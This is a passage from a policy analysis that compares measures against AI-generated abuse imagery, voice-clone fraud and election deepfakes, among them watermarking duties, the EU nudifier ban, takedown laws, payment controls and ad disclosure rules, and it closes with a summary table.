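Supporters of a model-level duty can argue that everyone who builds on a watermarked model inherits the watermark. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model may not know how to add a robust watermark, and Conventus Law notes that the softer wording leaves such companies dependent on the model's developer. Adding the watermark also seems to take little computing power. Retraining one of Rebuffi and colleagues' generators took 50 hours of GPU time, though commercial models are larger. Even a removable watermark would mark the output of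 people who download a model and use it unchanged.

Opponents can reply that the duty would burden developers who publish models openly while doing little about people who modify those models for abuse. A built-in message is also the same in every copy of a model, so it identifies the model but not the user.

The duty would also have had gaps from the start, because the Code binds only its signatories. Black Forest Labs signed, so the duty would have covered its new Flux models. Stability AI had not signed by November, so new Stable Diffusion models would have escaped. This assumes that a stricter or looser Code would not have changed either company's decision. A binding law could close that gap, but it couldn't recall weights already downloaded. In Wang and colleagues' study, developers named the base model for 22,135 prohibited models. Of these, 4,812 used the first two generations of Stable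 Diffusion, which date from 2022. People were still using and adapting those early models in 2026, and the models will continue to work however the next generation is marked.

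## Other places to intervene

Most alternatives to marking apply to parties other than the company that generated the file, such as the site that publishes it, the store that offers the app, the bank that sends the money or the campaign that pays for the ad. Many work even if nobody knows which tool made the file, so the coverage share doesn't limit them.

### Bans on undressing tools

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for marking ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which forbids putting on the market or using an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate such material, as on an undressing site, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards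 and generating the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification. The second condition covers chatbots and face-swap apps, so the ban applies to providers that mark their output and to ordinary businesses, as well as to purpose-built abuse tools.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that anyone who deliberately modifies such a model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The AI Act's exemption for personal use also puts private users largely beyond its reach, so only national criminal law applies to a teenager who runs a model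 at home.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The lower figure applies to small companies, so a site with a turnover of €1 million faces a fine of at most €70,000. An anonymous operator outside the EU may never pay it.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The only site that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is consistent with the ban mainly affecting operators within the EU's reach, but it is only one site.

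One day is too short a time to judge a ban. The October traffic provides a baseline, but a later fall could partly reflect users who get around the block and appear to be visiting from another country.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites seemed to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. But the person in the picture didn't exist, so the test can't prove that a site broke the ban, and nobody can tell from a picture alone whether its subject consented. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the services process photographs, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real pictures that people have donated. At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen,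 which is Alibaba's open-weight model. These labels come from the sites themselves, but they are more direct evidence of what such sites run than earlier studies had.

Enforcement will depend heavily on national authorities. Koever reports that Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act. The Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026) complained that Austria had not even named an authority. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, guidelines on the ban were still in draft, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

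Action against individual services has a better record, at least locally. In Australia, three undressing sites that together drew 100,000 visits a month from Australians withdrew from the country after an official warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and by the following summer ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. Italy's data protection authority barred one service from processing Italians' personal data, according to MLex (2025). None of these results shows how many users moved to another site, and a site that withdraws from one country can keep operating elsewhere.

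Minnesota went further than any other US state. Its nudification ban, in force from 1 August 2026, carried a penalty of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A small operator would therefore risk far more there than in the EU. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect. The district judge refused to block the law, chiefly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm. The US Justice Department supported xAI, and the judge remarked that the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

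Masnick, who has no sympathy for undressing apps, calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad". According to MPR News, the law forbids letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person with an intimate body part that the original photo doesn't show. That description would also cover adults who edit their own pictures. The EU's text has exceptions for consent and for edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts, so it should block less lawful use. But a cautious provider may still refuse all nudity because it can't verify consent.

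Britain has chosen a ban too. Digital Watch's *Italy orders Amazon to stop processing sensitive employee data after privacy ruling* mentions that the government was legislating against undressing tools and planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that refuse to comply with British rules. Such blocking would affect foreign operators that fines can't reach, although users can get around it.

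### Removal after publication

A removal duty applies to the site where an image appears, so it covers images from all four groups of tools. The Take It Down Act requires platforms in the United States to provide a way to report non-consensual intimate images. They must remove a reported image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026 and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

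The FTC began by writing to 12 companies that run undressing tools, accusing them of failing to provide a process for removal requests. A site could comply with this part of the Act by adding a reporting form and answering every request on time, while still offering its undressing tool. Two brief searches found no later FTC lawsuit under the Act. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, so a count of complaints may eventually be available.

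The best evidence that legal liability speeds up removal predates the Act. In 2024 Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringements, which US law obliges platforms to act on, and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. Repeating the experiment now would test whether the new duty also speeds up removal.

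The Act also gives platforms a strong incentive to remove whatever someone reports, including consensual adult work or a news photograph. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, and the Act protects them if they take down lawful material in good faith. The person who posted it has no formal right to contest the decision.

The duty also depends on victims finding the images. Software can reduce that burden by computing a fingerprint of a reported image and blocking later uploads that match it. SWGfL runs a service that computes the fingerprint on the victim's own device, so the image never leaves it. Digital Watch reports that British ministers want a single report to trigger removal and blocking across all platforms. A fingerprint, unlike a provenance mark, works whatever tool made the image, but it won't match a new image of the same person.

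A system based on removing images would do nothing about pages that link a person's biography or portrait to an undressing tool. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 sites associated with sexual deepfakes and leaked or candid pictures in late September, looking for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" such material. That is the basis for their headline figure of one in six women members, but manipulated images were live for only eight. For another 22, a page with the member's biography or portrait linked to an undressing tool.

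Governments can also seize a whole site. The US Justice Department seized several domains in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) reports that New York prosecutors took another 12 in September, which showed the likenesses of 1,200 people. Seizure removes far more at once than individual requests do. But in Shultz and colleagues' search, Google still returned results from seized domains for 26 members of the European Parliament. They recommend that search engines drop every result for a domain once it has been seized, which seems easy to do and carries little risk of removing anything lawful.

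### Stores, hosts and payment firms

An undressing site's operator may be anonymous and abroad, but the site still needs a host, visitors and a way to take payment. Mantzarlis found that the biggest sites relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta's services. The companies that meet these needs are large, easy to identify and sensitive to legal pressure.

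App stores can act within days, as they did after the Tech Transparency Project reported dozens of apps in January, but similar apps soon reappeared in the search results. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, had found no apps in either store made specifically to produce nude material and concluded that the stores were apparently keeping them out. The two findings are compatible, because most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project found advertised something else. Store review seems to stop only apps that state their purpose, so testing what an app produces would catch more of them than reading its description.

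The European Commission considers app stores often the main way people reach these tools, and search engines another. On the day the ban began, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps. Search is particularly important because undressing websites don't need an app store. In 2024 Google pledged to remove links to these sites on a large scale or push them far down its results. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited by the Fuller Project, found that Google had fallen short. Offlimits found guides to undressing sites among the first results of a simple search. Meta blocks searches for terms like "nudify" and has sued one provider over its adverts, but Marsh notes that the problem remained rife on Meta's platforms.

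Payment firms probably have the most leverage over services that charge. Civitai cited their pressure when it banned models of real people. The effect was larger in December 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of abuse videos. Within days, the site took down most of its videos, including everything from unverified uploaders. Many of those videos were lawful, and performers who depended on the site lost income. Card companies have no good way to distinguish consensual from non-consensual material, so they tend to cut off whole categories without giving those affected a hearing.

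Payment firms have no payments to cut off when a tool is free, but model repositories can still intervene. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that few of the demos on Hugging Face have any moderation. A repository could require a filter on every demo it hosts, which would hinder abuse by people without a powerful computer. Anyone, including researchers, could still download the weights.

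Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to take reasonable care, with liability for failing to prevent abuse. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks doesn't cover the sites in their study, which are small and only have to respond to notices. A duty on suppliers would avoid having to find each site's operator. The main danger is that a host facing liability may drop any customer with sexual content, because checking each customer costs more than losing one.

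### Checks on callers and voices

Caller authentication is the telephone network's counterpart to signed metadata. In the American system, which large carriers have had to use since 2021, the caller's phone company checks whether the caller is entitled to use the number shown and attaches a signed statement with one of three grades of confidence. The receiving company verifies the signature and can block the call or warn the recipient. This works whether the voice is real or cloned, but it only detects false numbers. A fraudster who calls from their own number passes the check, and calls through messaging apps never enter the system. Older parts of the phone network can also drop the signature.

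The fake Biden robocall exposed another weakness, because the phone company that later paid $1 million had given the calls the highest grade even though the number was false. A signature is only as reliable as the signer's checks, and a company that earns money from each call has little reason to check its customers strictly unless it expects a penalty. Authentication did help with tracing, because each signature identifies the company that let the call onto the phone network. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices apply to cloned voices, which gives officials a second basis for action.

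Consent checks apply earlier, at the company that clones the voice. They could reach providers that mark their output and other hosted services, but not models that fraudsters run on their own computers. Consumer Reports' test showed that requiring users to tick a box doesn't stop them from cloning a voice without consent. Having the speaker read a random sentence aloud is a much better barrier, though there seem to be no data on whether companies that require it have fewer fraudulent customers. It would also exclude people who have lost their voice to illness and want to rebuild it from old recordings. A strict rule would need an exception for them, which fraudsters would try to use.

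Families can protect themselves without any technology by agreeing on a password, as the FBI has recommended since 2024. A fraudster can clone a relative's voice and still not know the password. Businesses can use a question that an impostor is unlikely to be able to answer. Bloomberg reported that in July 2024 a caller imitating Ferrari's chief executive hung up when a colleague asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended. Such stories show that the method can work, but not how often people remember to use it when a relative seems to be in danger. Hanging up and calling back on a known number needs no preparation and may be easier to remember.

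### Delays and refunds

Bank controls have the best outcome data of any measure against voice fraud, although the data cover all payment scams, not just those with a cloned voice. A bank can intervene when it notices a customer sending an unusual sum to a new account, without knowing whether a voice was synthetic.

Stolen money moves quickly, so victims have little time to recover it. When they report bank-transfer fraud soon enough, the FBI's recovery team asks the banks involved to freeze the money. In 2024 it sought to freeze about $848 million and succeeded with $562 million, or 66%. The rate for all fraud is certainly much lower, because these were cases in which somebody noticed in time. Delaying a payment gives more victims time to notice the fraud before the money leaves their account. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than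 before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Police in Singapore can restrict a person's bank account for 30 days if they believe that the person is about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings.

Banks that hold suspicious payments also hold some honest ones. In a hypothetical example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software catches 60 of those and wrongly holds one honest payment in 1,000. About 1,000 honest customers would have to wait, or 17 for every fraud stopped. The wait may be acceptable for a transfer to a new account but not for a house purchase due to complete that afternoon.

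Reimbursement rules give banks a financial reason to do these checks well. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so the bank that opened an account for the fraudster also loses money. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first nine months.

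It is much less clear that the rule reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded 8% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but 12% higher losses. The rule clearly moved losses from victims to banks, but any deterrent effect has yet to show in total losses. Critics feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or attract false claims, which is why banks can refuse to refund grossly negligent customers and can deduct up to £100 from a refund.

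The rule also leaves out much of the fraud described earlier. It covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a large company that paid a fake chief executive would get nothing. It also excludes international transfers. Companies would probably benefit more from requiring a second department to confirm large payments. Such a department stopped the $2.85 million transfer from the New York investment firm.

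Making banks pay also leaves out the platforms where many scams begin. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to change its impersonation rule to address advertising systems that may help scammers find victims. A duty on platforms could be effective against adverts that use a celebrity's cloned voice, because the platform knows who paid for them.

### Rules for campaigns and platforms

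Disclosure laws for political ads apply to the person who pays, so it doesn't matter which tool made the ad as long as that person is known. They suit the campaigns that used AI under their own names in 2026, and most of those campaigns' ads carried no disclaimer. The laws do nothing about anonymous accounts or foreign operations.

In the United States, the main obstacle to laws against harmful synthetic media is the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually be narrowly designed to serve a compelling government interest, and courts protect political speech and satire especially strongly. California's AB 2839, passed in September 2024, banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. The law allowed parodies only if they carried a disclaimer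 in letters as large as the largest text in the video, which Kohls said would have filled the whole screen. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025.

That month Mendez also rejected a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. His reason this time was that Section 230, a federal statute that states can't override, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling makes it much harder to impose duties on platforms in the United States than in the EU, where the Digital Services Act already applies.

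Courts may uphold narrower laws. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that ads say who paid for them. A law requiring paid ads to carry a short notice when AI generated the footage would resemble that requirement more than California's ban did. The comparison is imperfect because knowing who paid for an ad helps voters judge its source, while knowing that AI generated the footage may tell them little about whether the message is true.

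Platforms can impose such rules without raising the same constitutional problem. Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content since November 2023, and Meta followed in January 2024. These policies cover only paid ads, and they rely on advertisers to answer honestly unless the platform checks. A surviving provenance mark could help it check. Stricter legal duties can backfire. When the EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect in October 2025, both companies stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of complying. This removed both deceptive and legitimate ads, and did not affect unpaid posts.

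Fact-checking can address unpaid posts, real footage with false captions and deepfakes from every kind of tool. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when X attaches a Community Note, a user-written correction that appears once people with differing views rate it helpful. After a note appeared, reposts fell by almost half compared with similar posts without one, but over the post's whole life they were only about 12% lower. This suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. Speed therefore matters more than better wording, and a watermark that quickly settles whether an image is synthetic could save a fact-checker some time. But haste also produces errors, and a wrong correction on the eve of an election may stay up until after the vote.

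### A cheap complement or a distraction

Supporters of marking can point out that it doesn't compete with most of these measures. Many large providers already mark their output, so the extra cost of a mandate would come mostly from bringing in the providers that don't and from building detectors. In the earlier invented example, a mandate prevented at least 1.3% of incidents if nobody switched tools. If the mandate cost less than about a fifth as much as a measure that prevented 6%, it would still prevent more incidents for the money.

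Marks can also support other measures. A mark on a picture from an undressing site could show that the operator was reselling a mainstream company's model, and the company could then close the operator's account. A platform could use marks to check an advertiser's disclosure. Both uses can work even if most harmful files are unmarked, because a single mark can be enough to start an inquiry.

The opposing argument is that marking lets companies and governments appear to act while the tools behind the abuse stay available. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, made part of this argument when the EU's ban on undressing tools began, saying that removing content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough". Her point supports doing more than marking, but it doesn't show that marking prevents other measures. The EU passed the ban in the same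 regulation that set the grace period for marks.

Competition for staff is a more serious concern than competition for lawmakers' attention. National authorities enforce both the marking duty and the ban, and both came fully into force on the same day. An official who spends a week testing whether a travel company's promotional pictures carry two layers of marks can't spend that week on an undressing site with millions of visitors. The marking duty covers far more companies, most of them easy to find and willing to answer letters, so an authority that measured its success by cases closed would tend to favour enforcing that duty over the ban. Nobody can yet say whether this is happening, but it would be simple to check in a year if authorities published how many staff hours they spent on each.

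The table gives judgments of how much of the harmful output from each group of tools each measure can reach. "Strong" means most of it, and "partial" means some. A measure with strong reach may still prevent little harm if nobody enforces it.

| Measure | Marking providers | Non-marking commercial providers | Open-weight models run at home | Purpose-built abuse tools | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
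| Provenance mandate | Strong | Partial | None | None | Works only if the provider complies; home users and abuse sites can leave marks out |
| Ban on undressing tools | Strong | Partial | None | Partial | Large companies are easy to fine; small foreign operators are not, and private use falls outside the EU ban |
| Removal duties and seizures | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | The tool is irrelevant, but someone must first find the published image |
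| App-store action | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | Small apps depend on the stores; websites and home software do not |
| Action by hosts, search engines and payment firms | None | Partial | Partial | Strong | Abuse sites need these suppliers; repositories can limit hosted models but not saved copies; large companies are unlikely to be cut off |
| Consent checks for voice cloning | Strong | Partial | None | None | Only a company that handles the recording can check, and small firms may do it badly |
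| Caller authentication | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Detects a false number whatever the voice, but not a fraudster's own number |
| Payment delays and refunds | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Act on the transfer, so the voice tool is irrelevant; refund rules exclude many business and foreign payments |
| Family passwords and calling back | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Defeat any cloned voice, but only if the person remembers to use them |
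| Disclosure laws for campaigns | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Cover any tool, but only when the advertiser is known |
| Rapid fact-checking | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Covers any tool and fakes made without AI, but usually arrives after much of the sharing |
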